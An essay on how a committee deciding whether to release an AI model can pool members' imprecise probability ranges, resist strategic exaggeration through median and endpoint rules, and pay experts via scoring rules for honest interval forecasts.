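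Nakamura proves that a planner who follows every unanimous preference can give all members positive weight only if there is one probability that all of them consider *most* plausible. Broad agreement isn't enough. Suppose A's most plausible figure is 0.30 and B's is 0.31, and the committee treats 0.31 as fully plausible. There is then an option that matters only to A and does very slightly worse than the alternative at 0.31. A overlooks the shortfall because 0.31 is not A's best guess, but the committee counts it in full and rejects the option, even though A wants it and B is indifferent.

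More careful questioning of the experts will rarely remove such a small difference. A committee should ask members for their most plausible probabilities as well as their ranges, but it shouldn't delay a decision until those probabilities match exactly. The theorem shows that some option would cause a conflict, but it doesn't show that any option on the committee's list does.

Some members may decline to say which option is better. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, propose that if no member is willing to say that one option is at least as good as another, the committee shouldn't say so either. Their first theorem shows that when each member cares about something the others don't, a committee following this rule can give weight to only one member's values, unless the members it gives weight to all hold the same single probability, not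 just the same range of probabilities.

In their example, a reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70 in one state and the reverse in the other, while the status quo gives both 0. Both think the probability of Ann's good state is between 0.2 and 0.8. If it were 0.8, Ann would gain 10 in expectation from the reform, so she won't say that the status quo is at least as good. Bob won't either, because he would gain 10 if it were 0.2. Under the principle, the committee therefore cannot call the status quo at least as good, although the reform leaves Ann and Bob 40 worse off in total in either state. Their shared hesitation is spurious because they base it on different probabilities.

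Kurata and Nakamura therefore restrict the principle to options whose outcomes all members value alike. Suppose the reform would give both Ann and Bob 30 in a good state and −70 in a bad one, so it is worthwhile only if the good state has a probability of at least 0.7. Ann puts that probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and Bob puts it between 0.2 and 0.3. Neither is sure that the reform is worthwhile, but a committee that used only 0.8 would approve it. To prevent this, the restricted principle requires the committee to keep at least one probability from 0.3 to 0.6 in its set.

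For every combination of one probability from each member, the committee must keep some weighted average of those probabilities. It must therefore keep every probability that all the members accept. Together with the second theorem of Danan and colleagues, this means that a committee with shared values should use a set that includes every probability all members accept and only weighted averages of the members' probabilities. When members don't share values, the committee shouldn't treat their silence as a judgment on the option. It should ask each member which possibility keeps them from taking a position.

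### Decisions that new evidence undoes

When evidence arrives, a committee can update its pooled estimate, or the members can update their own estimates and pool them again. The two procedures may lead to different decisions. Averaging can also reject an option that every member prefers. In an example from Dietrich, two men are considering a duel, and each thinks he has an 85% chance of winning. Winning is worth 1 to each man, while losing is worth −5 to the first and 0 to the second. Both want to fight, but a group that averaged their probabilities and values would calculate an expected value of −0.75 and refuse.

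They then learn that the second man does not have the better weapon he thought he probably had. If each man updates his probabilities and the group then averages them, it puts the first man's chance of winning at 72% and still refuses the duel, which it values at about −0.19. If the group averages the original probabilities and then updates, that chance is 83%, and the duel is now worth about 0.08.

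Dietrich shows that *geometric* pooling avoids this problem. With two members, the group multiplies their probabilities for each state, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to 1. News that rules out some states doesn't change the ratios between the probabilities of the others, and geometric pooling depends only on those ratios, so the group reaches the same probabilities whether it pools before or after the news. He proves that, with three or more states, a group that updates by Bayes' rule must pool beliefs geometrically and average values, perhaps with unequal weights. The proof also assumes that small changes in members' views never cause jumps in the group's views, that the group respects agreement at least when all beliefs are identical, and that there is always some state that no member has ruled out.

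Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, argues that it should sometimes matter whether a group averages its members' opinions before or after updating on new evidence. In Yang's example, Alice gives a 90% chance of no disease outbreak and a 10% chance of a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. When an outbreak occurs, Alice becomes certain that it is mild and Bob remains certain that it is severe, so averaging their new opinions gives 50% each. But Alice had thought any outbreak unlikely, which is a reason to trust her less. Averaging the original forecasts and then updating gives a severe outbreak a probability of about 91%. Geometric pooling gives no answer, because each outcome has zero probability in one of the two forecasts. The example is a good reason for a committee to keep its members' original forecasts. Otherwise, a member who was badly surprised will look as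 reliable as one who saw the problem coming.

Caution can also make a committee inconsistent over time. Maximin on bare outcomes gave the same score before and after a test, but maximin on experts' averages may give different scores. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, study a committee that follows its experts when they agree and otherwise chooses the option whose worst average across the experts is best. The example below adapts their climate policy example to a model with one serious weakness and two rollout plans that put their safeguards in different places.

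| Plan | Weakness in chemistry | Weakness in hacking | Weakness in persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Plan 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

All the experts give chemistry a probability of one-third, but they disagree completely about how to divide the other two-thirds between hacking and persuasion. Plan 2 averages about 6.7 however the two-thirds is divided. Plan 1 averages only 3.3 if all of it goes to hacking, so the committee chooses Plan 2.

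A test then shows whether the weakness is in persuasion. If it is, Plan 1 is better by 11 to 10. If it isn't, the experts' updated probabilities for chemistry range from one-third to 1. The worst average is then 3.3 for Plan 1 and 0 for Plan 2, so the committee prefers Plan 1 in this case too. It regrets choosing Plan 2 whatever the test shows, and it could have known this beforehand. Plan 2 had looked safe because it covered both hacking and persuasion, but that advantage disappears once the committee knows the result.

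Bastianello and colleagues repair the rule by adding imaginary experts to the panel. Each imaginary expert takes the probabilities of the test results from one real expert and, for each result, adopts the updated opinion of any real expert, possibly a different one each time. One imaginary expert is certain that the weakness is in chemistry, although every real expert gives that a probability of one-third. Plan 2's worst average is now 0 from the start, so the committee chooses Plan 1 and never regrets it.

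The repair can also overturn a unanimous recommendation. Suppose Plan 3 is worth 10 if the weakness is in chemistry and 0 otherwise. Every real expert gives it an average of 3.3 and prefers Plan 2. With the imaginary experts included, the worst average is about 1.1 for Plan 3 and 0 for Plan 2, so the committee chooses Plan 3 against the advice of everyone it consulted. Bastianello and colleagues accept this as a consequence of the extra uncertainty that the test introduces, but it is a serious drawback, even for the sake of consistency. A committee could instead decide at the outset what it will do after each test result and keep to that, which avoids overruling its real experts but may leave it wishing later that it could change course.

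### Pool first or judge first

A committee can pool its members' ranges and then apply a choice rule, or it can let each member apply the rule and then count their choices. With the three ranges for full release given earlier, A's midpoint is 40, B's is 20 and C's is −30. Staged release scores 15, so A and B choose full release, C chooses staged release, and full release wins the vote. If the committee averages the ranges first, full release scores 10 and staged release wins. The results differ because the average reflects how bad C thinks the worst case is, whereas the vote counts only which option C chose.

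Pooling members' factual estimates before judging the options is usually better when the members share a value scale and differ only about the facts. It also gives them a chance to share evidence. Suppose making a pathogen requires two skills, and two members have each found a different one in the model. Judging the options separately, both might approve a release they would reject if they shared their findings.

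When members also differ in their values, pooling their ranges mixes disagreements about facts with disagreements about values. C's low end of −140 might mean that C expects more people to get hurt than A does, or that C expects the same number but considers the harm worse. Evidence might settle the first disagreement but not the second. The committee should therefore ask members for the scenarios, their probabilities and the number of people affected before asking how they value the outcomes.

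The committee can then pool the answers about facts and let each member use them to judge the options by their own values. If A and B settle on a probability of 0.7 that the model will help small firms, A expects to gain 4 from release and B to lose 4. They no longer agree about release, and they can discuss whether small firms' gains justify large firms' losses. If the members can agree only on a set of probabilities, each can check the options at every probability in it. If they all favour an option at every one, their support for it doesn't depend on contradictory beliefs.

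## Exaggerating a range to move the committee

The choice rule also determines which numbers a dishonest member would gain by misstating. Maximin counts only low ends, so nobody gains by inflating a high end. The Hurwicz rule counts both ends in proportion to their weights. If the low end has a weight of 0.8, lowering it by 10 takes 8 points off an option's score, while lowering the high end by 10 takes off only 2. Under the midpoint rule, misstating either end by the same amount has the same effect, so a dishonest member can pick whichever one colleagues find harder to check.

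Under minimax regret, an option's score also depends on the ends of the other options' ranges. In the linked version of the running example, staged release wins with a largest regret of 60, against 80 for full release and 100 for withholding. Suppose the committee takes the whole table from one specialist, who secretly wants full release and reports its best outcome as 121 instead of 100. Full release's largest regret stays at 80, because it arises in the bad state. But staged release's regret in the good state rises from 60 to 81, so full release wins.

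The specialist could instead misstate any of four entries. The table shows how much each one must change, with the rest unchanged, before the committee switches from staged to full release.

| Entry | True value | Midpoint rule | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release, low end | −10 | below −20 | below −80 |
| Staged release, high end | 40 | below 30 | below 20 |
| Full release, low end | −80 | above −70 | above −60 |
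| Full release, high end | 100 | above 110 | above 120 |

The top row shows how exaggerating out of caution can backfire. Suppose the specialist wants the model withheld and reports a low end of −90 for staged release to turn the committee against it. Under minimax regret, staged release then has a largest regret of 90, compared with 100 for withholding and 80 for full release, so the committee releases the model to everyone. Under the midpoint rule, the committee does the same once the reported low end drops below −20. Making one option look worse helps whichever option ranks next, which may be the riskiest. To get the model withheld under minimax regret, the specialist would have to report low ends below −100 for both kinds of release.

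### How far one member has to go

Most committees pool several reports, which limits how far one member can move the decision by exaggerating. Suppose a maximin committee faces risks even from withholding the model, with a range of −20 to 0. Members A, B and C put the low end of staged release at −8, −10 and −12. All three figures are better than the low ends of withholding (−20) and full release (−80), so the committee should choose staged release. C wants the model withheld anyway, perhaps out of loyalty to a rival developer.

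| Pooling rule for low ends | Honest result | C forces withholding by reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Worst report counts | −12 | anything below −20 |
| Average | −10 | anything below −42 |
| Median | −10 | impossible |

If the committee uses the worst report, C needs only a modest lie, and A and B can do nothing about it, because no report of theirs can raise the worst one. If the committee averages the reports, C needs a much bigger lie, because A's and B's reports dilute it. But C can spread the lie over two rows, which a committee looking for one outrageous number would miss. If C also claims that withholding could not lead to any loss, the average low end for withholding rises from −20 to about −13, and C then needs to report a low end for staged release only a little below −22.

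Averaging also invites retaliation. Suppose C reports −43, just enough to tip the decision. A can undo that by changing −8 to −6, C can answer with −46, and so on. The committee could stop the escalation by limiting what members may report, but then the limits determine the outcome. Suppose A and B both report the upper limit of 40 and C reports the lower limit. If the lower limit is −100, the average is about −7 and staged release survives. With a lower limit of −200, the average is −40 and C prevails over both A and B.

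### Why the median resists

Under the median, C cannot get the lower result C wants by misreporting. C's true figure is already below the median of −10, so reporting a lower figure changes nothing. Reporting a figure above −10 can only raise the median.

The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that this holds generally if each member has *single-peaked* preferences over the published number, meaning that the member likes one value best and moving further from it in either direction is always worse. The median is then strategy-proof, which means that no member can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

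Moulin also found the other strategy-proof rules. In these rules, the committee adds fixed reports from imaginary members, known as phantom voters, and takes the median of all the reports. With three real members and four phantoms, putting two phantoms at each extreme gives the median of the real reports, while putting three at the bottom and one at the top gives the lowest real report. A committee can therefore choose how cautious the rule is by choosing where to put the phantoms, provided it does so before anyone reports.

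Miller (2026), in *The Limits of Tolerance*, extends this to whole ranges. He counts one range as lying between two others if its low end lies between their low ends and its high end between their high ends. He assumes that each member has a favourite range and never prefers another range to one that lies between it and the favourite. Under this assumption, a rule that treats all members alike is strategy-proof if and only if it is a median with phantom ranges added.

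A strategy-proof rule must therefore combine the low ends without using the high ends, and vice versa. It cannot give more weight to members with narrow ranges, which many committees would find natural because those members seem to know more. Otherwise, a member could gain influence over the low end by pretending to be sure about the high end.

Miller then adds a mild requirement, that raising every reported range by 5 should raise the pooled range by 5. Only what he calls *endpoint rules* remain. The committee picks two whole numbers, *p* and *q*, and publishes the *p*-th lowest low end and the *q*-th highest high end, where *p* + *q* can be at most one more than the number of members. For three members, *p* = *q* = 1 gives the widest span, *p* = *q* = 2 gives the medians, and *p* = 1 with *q* = 3 gives a very pessimistic result, the lowest low end and the lowest high end. The limit rules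 out *p* = *q* = 3, which would give the overlap of the members' ranges, because that overlap may be empty, as noted earlier. Averaging isn't an endpoint rule, which fits with C being able to move the average by exaggerating.

### Odd and even committees

Several rules still remain, and Yu (2026), in *Strategy-proof interval aggregation*, narrows them down by also requiring efficiency. A pooled range is efficient if any other range that would please one member more would please another less. Yu proves that with an odd number of members, the median rule is the only one that is efficient, strategy-proof and *anonymous* (it treats all members alike). With an even number, no rule has all three properties.

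The widest span fails on efficiency because all the members may prefer the same alternative range. Suppose A and B both report −20 to −10 and C reports 10 to 20, so the committee publishes −20 to 20. The high end is 30 too high for A and B, and the low end is 30 too low for C. If these are the errors they mind most, all three would prefer −15 to 15.

With four members there are two middle reports at each end, so the committee must choose one or average them. Suppose two members report −40 to 40 and the other two are certain that the value is 0. If the committee takes the lower middle figure at each end, it publishes −40 to 0. Everyone might prefer 0 to 40, which matches the first pair's high end and the second pair's low end. Taking the higher figure fails in the opposite case, where the committee publishes 0 to 40 and everyone prefers −40 to 0. Averaging the two middle figures, the usual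 way to compute a median, again lets members gain by lying. If the low ends are −30, −20, −10 and 0, the average of the middle two is −15. The member who believes −20 can report −30 instead, which moves the published figure to exactly −20.

I think this problem is tolerable for a committee of four, which can keep a strategy-proof rule and accept an occasional inefficient range. Adding a fifth member would solve the problem more neatly.

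Deals between members are a more serious weakness. Suppose A believes −60 to 40, B believes −40 to 60 and C believes −20 to 20. The median low end is −40 and the median high end is 40. A cares mainly about the low end and B about the high end, so they agree to both report −60 to 60. The committee then publishes −60 to 60, which gives A the low end it wanted and B the high end. Yu proves that the only strategy-proof rules immune to such deals are those that fix one end of the range in advance and those that respond to a single member's report. This is less of a problem for a maximin committee than for others. Because it uses only the low ends, it can collect those alone and take their median, which leaves members nothing to trade.

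### Members care about the option

All these theorems assume that members care how close the published range is to their own. This is reasonable when the range is the decision, as in Miller's examples of legislators who set a range of sentences for judges to choose from and evaluators who decide how far left or right a language model's answers may lean. But members of a deployment committee mostly care which option the committee chooses, and the range is only a means of choosing it.

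Suppose a committee uses the midpoint rule to decide whether to deploy or withhold a model, and withholding is certain to be worth 0. The members' ranges for deployment are as follows.

| | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| A | −10 to 14 | 2 |
| B | −30 to 26 | −2 |
| C | −20 to 10 | −5 |
| Medians of the ends | −20 to 14 | −3 |

The pooled midpoint is below 0, so the committee withholds the model. A disagrees because A's own midpoint is 2. If A reports a high end of 30 instead of 14, the three high ends become 30, 26 and 10, and their median rises from 14 to 26. The pooled range then becomes −20 to 26, with a midpoint of 3, and the committee deploys the model.

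A's lie got the model deployed, which is what A wanted. By the theorems' standard the lie was a mistake, because it moved the published high end 12 points away from 14, A's own figure, but A didn't care about the published high end. A also didn't need to know what B and C would report. When the alternative is a sure 0, reporting a higher high end can never hurt a member who favours deployment.

The same gap explains why C could easily force withholding in the maximin example when the worst report counted. Taking the worst report is one of Miller's endpoint rules, so it is strategy-proof in his sense. With honest reports, the published figure was −12, which was C's own, so C would have been satisfied if C had cared about the figure.

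The committee can stop A's exaggeration from changing the decision by computing each member's midpoint first and then taking the median. The midpoints are 2, −2 and −5, so the median is −2 and the committee withholds. A's lie raises A's midpoint from 2 to 10, but the median stays at −2. The same method works for any Hurwicz weight, as long as the committee applies the same weight to every member's range. It works because the sign of the median midpoint shows which option most members favour, so the procedure amounts to a majority vote.

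### Three or more options

The repair works only if the outcome of withholding is certain to be 0. Suppose the outcomes of staged and full release are both uncertain, and the committee takes the median of the members' midpoints for each option.

| | Staged release | Full release |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 20 |
| B | 16 | 10 |
| C | 8 | −10 |
| Median | 12 | 10 |

Staged release wins, but A prefers full release. If A reports a midpoint of 6 for staged release, that option's median drops to 8 and full release wins. If these were the only two options, the committee could instead ask each member how much better full release is than staged release. The honest answers are 8, −6 and −18, so the median is −6 and staged release wins. A can't raise that median by exaggerating, because A's answer of 8 is already above it.

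With withholding back on the list, the committee has three pairs of options to compare, and the majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose A ranks withholding first, then staged release, then full release; B ranks staged release first, then full release, then withholding; and C ranks full release first, then withholding, then staged release. Two of the three members prefer withholding to staged release, two prefer staged to full release, and two prefer full release to withholding. The committee needs some way to break the cycle, and any method it uses can give a member a reason to lie.

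A voting rule is strategy-proof if it never gives a member a reason to misstate their ranking of the options. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that every such rule is a dictatorship, in which one particular member's favourite always wins, provided that the rule always picks a single option, at least three options can win, and members may rank the options in any order. Collecting ranges instead of rankings doesn't avoid the problem, since a rule that gave nobody a reason to misstate a range would also give a strategy-proof rule for rankings.

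One of several ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to vote on only two options, because majority voting is then strategy-proof. For this reason, *An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty* (Surugue and Destercke, 2026) considers tactical voting only with three or more candidates. But somebody has to decide which two options reach the vote, and that choice may be easier to manipulate than the vote.

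A committee can also prevent strategic voting if its members' rankings follow a pattern. Withholding, staged release and full release run from most to least cautious. If nobody ranks staged release last, each member can name a favourite and the committee can take the middle one in that order. This is Moulin's median again, applied to options instead of numbers, and it is strategy-proof. In the running example, members who accept the table and differ only in their Hurwicz weight never rank staged release last. But a member who expects a hacking tool to leak from the vetted group while most defenders still have no access might do so. Suppose that member likes full release best and withholding second, while one of the other two members favours withholding and the other favours staged release. An honest vote would make staged release, the member's worst outcome, the middle choice, so the member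 does better by voting for withholding, which then wins.

Rules can also use lotteries. Karmokar, Kumar and Sadhukhan (2026), in *Strategy-proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility*, recall Gibbard's later result on such rules. If the rule must adopt any option that everyone ranks first, the only strategy-proof lotteries are *random dictatorships*, which pick a member with fixed probabilities and adopt that member's favourite. Nobody gains by lying, but one reckless member in a committee of three can create a one-in-three chance of full release.

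The committee could instead draw up a shortlist and let someone else make the final choice. If members regard every shortlisted option as equally likely to be chosen, a rule that shortlists the favourites of two fixed members is strategy-proof. Karmokar and colleagues find that with exactly three options and at least four members, lotteries over shortlists also allow some rules that are not just mixtures of these two-member rules. A deployment committee could easily have that size, but it would have trouble meeting the condition that members see all shortlisted options as equally likely. If the developer's executives choose from the shortlist, members will expect them to pick the widest release on it. Karmokar and colleagues show that once members may hold such expectations, the only rules left are random dictatorships.

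The theorem also proves only that somebody could gain by lying in some situation. It doesn't establish how often such situations arise, or whether the member would notice. Suppose five members each vote for one option, the option with the most votes wins, and the more cautious option wins a tie. One member puts a weight of 0.3 on the worst case, and so scores full release at 46, staged release at 25 and withholding at 0. Two colleagues will vote to withhold. The other two will vote together for either staged or full release, but the member doesn't know which. Voting for staged release instead of full release gains the member 25 if those two support staged release, and loses 46 if they support full release.

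Surugue and Destercke model voters in this position, who have only a set of probabilities for how the others will vote. A voter who goes by the worst case switches only if switching can't lower the expected result under any of those probabilities, so such a voter stays honest here. If the member instead applies the same Hurwicz weight of 0.3 to the tactical question, switching scores 0.7 × 25 − 0.3 × 46 = 3.7, and the member votes tactically. Keeping votes secret until everyone has voted makes this kind of calculation harder, but it would not have stopped A from inflating the high end in the two-option example, where the lie was safe whatever the others did.

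### What the member is after

Two kinds of committee member can have a reason to misreport. The first wants the committee to choose the option she honestly believes is best. A was such a member. A's own range had a midpoint of 2, which made deployment the better option, and A lied only because taking the medians of the ends would have led the committee to a different choice. Taking the median of the midpoints instead removes A's reason to lie, with little downside for the committee.

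The other kind of member wants the same outcome whatever the facts are. Suppose B, whose honest midpoint is −2, will receive a bonus if the committee deploys the model. B reports a range with a midpoint of 5. The three midpoints are now 5, 2 and −5, the median is 2, and the committee deploys. The rule has worked correctly, but for members like B, a median turns a report into a vote, and the range they write down shows only which side they are on.

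If all three members have fixed aims, the committee's median contains no information about the model. Members who want deployment report a value above 0 and members who want withholding report one below it, so the result would be the same if the model were twice as dangerous. A strategy-proof rule therefore protects well against members who exaggerate to advance their honest beliefs, but poorly against members with a stake in the outcome. The committee has to exclude members with such a stake or give them a reason to be accurate, such as payment that depends on how their forecasts turn out.

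### Experiments with means and medians

In laboratory experiments, people exaggerate when a group averages their reports, and exaggerate less when the group takes the median. Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation*, put 135 students at the University of Cyprus into groups of five, which they reshuffled after each of about 80 rounds. Each group voted on a number from 1 to 100. Every student had an assigned ideal number and earned more the closer the group's number came to it. Students could see one another's ideal numbers and watch the votes change until time ran out. A third of the students were in groups that took the mean of the votes, a third in groups that took the mean after dropping the highest and lowest votes, and a third in groups that took the median.

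| Rule | Average gap between vote and ideal number | Average gap between result and the middle member's ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20.28 | 16.95 |
| Mean without highest and lowest | 19.53 | 13.26 |
| Median | 12.54 | 2.30 |

Dropping the extreme votes, a popular remedy familiar from figure skating, hardly reduced exaggeration. The difference between the first two gaps, 20.28 and 19.53, is not statistically significant. Louis and colleagues explain why with a game in which members can coordinate. Unless the group discards every vote except the middle one, nearly everyone whose ideal is below the result should vote for the minimum, and nearly everyone whose ideal is above it should vote for the maximum. In one of their examples, rescaled from 0 to 100, the ideal numbers are 5, 15, 25, 65 and 85. Honest votes average 39, while strategic votes are 0, 0, 0, 100 and 100, which average 40.

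The mean of 40 in that example is just the percentage of members who wanted a higher number, so the fact that the lies nearly cancel does not support averaging. The mean becomes a head count, much as the median does when members have fixed aims, and it depends on where the scale happens to end.

The median did less well in a more complicated task. In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems. A Laboratory Experiment* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021), 120 participants in groups of five divided 100 units of money among three projects. Only 18.96% of votes were exactly honest under the median rule, compared with 6.18% under the mean. Participants quickly learned that honesty didn't help them under the mean. When they didn't know each other's ideal divisions, the share of honest votes under the mean fell from about 21% in the first round to about 2% in the fifth.

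This median rule was not fully strategy-proof, because the medians for three projects need not add up to 100 and the experimenters scaled them until they did. In one set-up, a participant whose ideal was 20, 20 and 60 would get 12.5, 12.5 and 75 if everyone voted honestly. If she asked for 35, 35 and 30 instead, she would get exactly her ideal. None of the participants in that position found this strategy. Most of the dishonesty consisted of votes that made no difference to the voter's payoff. About 60% of votes under the median rule were as good for the voter as any other vote would have been if everyone else had been honest, and many of these were dishonest. Average payoffs were about 18% higher under the median rule than under the mean.

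Neither experiment closely matches a deployment committee. The participants had assigned ideals, not beliefs about an uncertain fact, so they resemble members with fixed aims more than members trying to estimate the risk correctly. They also earned a little more for every step closer to their ideal, whereas a yes-or-no deployment decision gives members a stronger reason to lie when the result is close to the threshold.

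I think one finding from Cyprus does carry over. Under the median, exaggeration by the members with the most extreme ideals rarely changed the result, but they still voted about 18.6 away from those ideals, almost exactly as far as under the mean. A committee that keeps its members' original ranges to check later who was right should therefore not assume that using a median made members report those ranges honestly.

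## Rewarding experts for honest ranges

A committee that wants honest reports can pay its experts using a *scoring rule*, a formula that grades or pays a forecaster once the outcome is known. Scoring rules are hard to write for a bare range of consequences. An outcome of 30 fits a range of −80 to 100, but also one of −1,000,000 to 1,000,000, which will hardly ever be wrong. Most of the theory therefore deals with probabilities, and the experts below report an interval of probabilities, such as 50% to 70%.

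### Paying for a single probability

Suppose an expert thinks there is a 60% chance that further tests will find a dangerous ability in a model. The committee asks her for a probability *r* and grades it with the *quadratic score*, also known as the Brier score. Her penalty is (1 − *r*)² if the tests find the ability and *r*² if they don't, so she expects a penalty of

0.6(1 − *r*)² + 0.4*r*² = (*r* − 0.6)² + 0.24.

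If a forecaster believes the probability is 60%, her expected penalty is smallest, at 0.24, when she reports exactly 60%. Reporting 80% raises it to 0.28, and reporting 100% raises it to 0.40. If the committee pays her $10,000 times (1 − penalty), she expects $7,600 for reporting 60% and $7,200 for reporting 80%. A score is *strictly proper* if reporting her true belief always gives the forecaster a better expected result than any other report.

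Some sensible-looking formulas fail this test. If the penalty were the distance between the report and the outcome, her expected penalty would be 0.6(1 − *r*) + 0.4*r* = 0.6 − 0.2*r*, so she would do best by claiming to be certain (*r* = 1).

Betting can also reveal what someone believes, but it encourages bluffing. *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2011) gives an example based on a point by the statistician Bruno de Finetti. A bookmaker must name one price at which he will either buy or sell a bet on an event. He thinks the event has a 50% chance but expects his customer to think 75%, so he names a price of 70% and the customer still buys. A scoring rule removes this reason to bluff because the expert isn't trading with anyone.

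### An expert who cannot choose a report

Suppose the expert can say only that the probability is between 50% and 70%, but the committee wants one number. If the true probability is *p*, reporting *r* gives an expected penalty of (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

| Report | Expected penalty if 50% is right | Expected penalty if 70% is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.29 | 0.21 |
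| 80% | 0.34 | 0.22 |

The expert can rule out 80%, because 70% is better at every probability she considers plausible. She can't rank 50%, 60% and 70%, because their order depends on which probability is right. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues prove in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* that the forecasts that are best for at least one of her plausible probabilities are exactly those probabilities. A committee could therefore learn her interval by asking for every forecast she would be willing to give. But the committee pays her for only one of them, so she has no reason to list them all.

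An expert whose probability is an interval needs a rule for choosing a single number to submit. If she minimizes her worst-case expected penalty under the quadratic score, she reports the point in her interval nearest to 50%, as Schervish and colleagues show. An expert with an interval of 20% to 30% would say 30%, and one with 10% to 90% would say 50%, which guarantees a penalty of 0.25 whatever happens. The 50% comes from the quadratic formula, not from anything about the model. Under another strictly proper score in the same paper, the safe report is about 57.7%, so the expert with the wider interval would give that figure.

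### Why no ordinary score rewards an honest interval

A committee could score the interval itself, but simple ways of doing this can reward dishonest reports. Seidenfeld and colleagues begin with a lenient formula that scores the top of the interval if the event happens and the bottom if it doesn't. An expert can then avoid any penalty by always reporting 0% to 100%. If the committee adds a penalty equal to the interval's width, a report of 25% to 75% receives a total penalty of about 0.56 whatever happens, while a flat 50% receives 0.25. An expert who believes 25% to 75% therefore does better by reporting 50% and hiding her uncertainty.

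A smaller penalty for width doesn't solve the problem. If the penalty is a quarter of the interval's width, reporting 25% to 75% gives a total penalty of about 0.19 whatever happens. The total is 0.21 for 40% to 60%, and 0.25 for either a flat 50% or 0% to 100%. Experts who believe any of these last three will therefore all report 25% to 75%.

Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that no formula can always make an honest range the expert's only best report if the penalty is a single number that changes smoothly with the report. For an event that either happens or doesn't, each report has a pair of penalties, one for each outcome. If both penalties for an honest report were higher than those for some other report, the expert would switch. So whenever one penalty goes up the other must go down, and all the pairs lie along a single curve. But the two ends of an interval can vary separately, so the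 possible intervals fill an area. A smooth formula that maps this area onto a curve must give two different intervals the same pair of penalties, so an expert who holds one of those intervals loses nothing by reporting the other.

In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler extend the proof to formulas that allow infinite penalties. They also show that giving up smoothness helps only if the score jumps almost everywhere. They propose requiring only that an honest report be among the best-scoring reports. Every formula that meets this requirement and some mild conditions, such as a better score for beliefs closer to the truth, scores an interval as if it were one number inside it, such as its midpoint. A midpoint formula gives an expert who reports 50% to 70% the same score as one who reports 60%, and Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler accept that such a formula is useless for finding out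 what somebody believes.

*The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* (Schoenfield 2017) shows a related result about accuracy instead of payment. For any interval on a yes-or-no question, some single probability is at least as accurate whether or not the event happens. As a single probability rises from 0 to 1, its accuracy if the event happens rises smoothly from the worst possible score to the best, so at some point it equals the interval's score. If the two then differed when the event doesn't happen, one would be more accurate in that case and equally accurate in the other. Schoenfield assumes that no reasonable measure of accuracy lets a coherent belief be beaten this way, so the two must tie.

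The case for reporting intervals therefore has to rest on something other than accuracy, and Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler rest it on the quality of the evidence. Someone who has tossed an unfamiliar coin dozens of times and found it fair is better informed than someone who calls it fair without having seen it, and an interval can express that difference. The next toss can't reveal the difference, which helps explain why a payment based on that toss has trouble rewarding it.

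Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, consider a weaker demand, that an honest report should never do worse than another at any probability the expert considers plausible. They prove that if the expert hears nothing from the decision maker, a score meets this demand only if it is the same for every report. To see why, compare the reports "60%" and "0% to 100%":

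- An expert who considers every probability possible must do at least as well with "0% to 100%", whatever the true probability is.
- An expert who is sure of 60% must do at least as well with "60%" when the true probability is 60%.

The two reports must therefore pay the same on average when the true probability is 60%. The gap between their average payments changes linearly with the true probability. Since the gap is never negative and is zero at 60%, which is between the ends of the scale, it must be zero everywhere. The same reasoning applies to every other report except a flat 0% or a flat 100%, which the committee can still punish when it proves wrong. Apart from those two exceptions, the payment can depend on what happens but not on what the expert said.

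A committee that knows its experts judge by the worst case can partly solve the problem of rewarding honest ranges by asking for one end of the range at a time. Seidenfeld and colleagues give a formula in which an expert who reports probability *r* gets a penalty of (1 − *r*)² if the event happens and 1 + *r*² if it doesn't. A worst-case expert whose range is 50% to 70% then does best by reporting 50%, and a mirror-image formula makes her report 70%. Adding the two penalties together removes the incentive to report either end honestly. An expert who has no idea and honestly reports 0% to 100% gets a total penalty of 2, but she would get only 1.5 by reporting 50% for both ends. The paper's solution is to rank results by one score and use the other only to break ties. Payments in money can't reproduce that ranking, because a large enough gain on one score makes up for a loss on the other. The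 committee could instead hire two experts with the same evidence and pay each for one end.

### Telling the expert how the committee will choose

Singh and colleagues trace the difficulty to the expert's indecision and let the committee resolve it for her. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The committee announces the rule it will use to turn an interval into a choice.
2. The expert reports an interval.
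3. The committee applies the rule to her report and adopts the option that comes out best.
4. Once the outcome is known, the expert receives a fixed fee plus a small share of the resulting value.

In the linked version of the running example, the expert puts the probability of the bad state between 0.2 and 0.6, and the committee compares options by their worst average. The committee pays her $1,000 plus $10 for each unit of value. If she is honest, it chooses staged release as before, because that option's worst average is 10. Her expected pay, judged by the same rule, is $1,100. A lie that led to full release, whose worst average is −8, would cut her pay to $920, and one that led to withholding would cut it to $1,000. Singh and colleagues prove that honesty is never worse than lying under any announced rule, because the committee already picks the option she would pick for herself.

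But the expert can sometimes earn just as much from a different report. The committee chooses staged release whenever the top of the reported interval is between about 0.46 and 0.8, so she would earn the same by reporting exactly 0.5. The paper shows that this happens under every announced rule that respects agreement, meaning the rule prefers an option that is better at every probability in the interval. The committee gets the right decision but can't rely on the interval, which matters if it wants to pool her report with others or use it again for the next model.

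The proof also assumes that she applies the committee's rule to her own pay, which announcing the rule doesn't ensure. Suppose she goes by her best-case pay instead. At a probability of 0.2, full release would bring her $1,640 and staged release $1,300, so she reports 0.2 to 0.4. That report raises the worst average of full release to 28, against 20 for staged release, and the committee releases the model to everyone.

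The expert's share must also be a share of value as the committee measures it, including harm to people who never use the model. A share of the developer's revenue would reward her for ignoring that harm.

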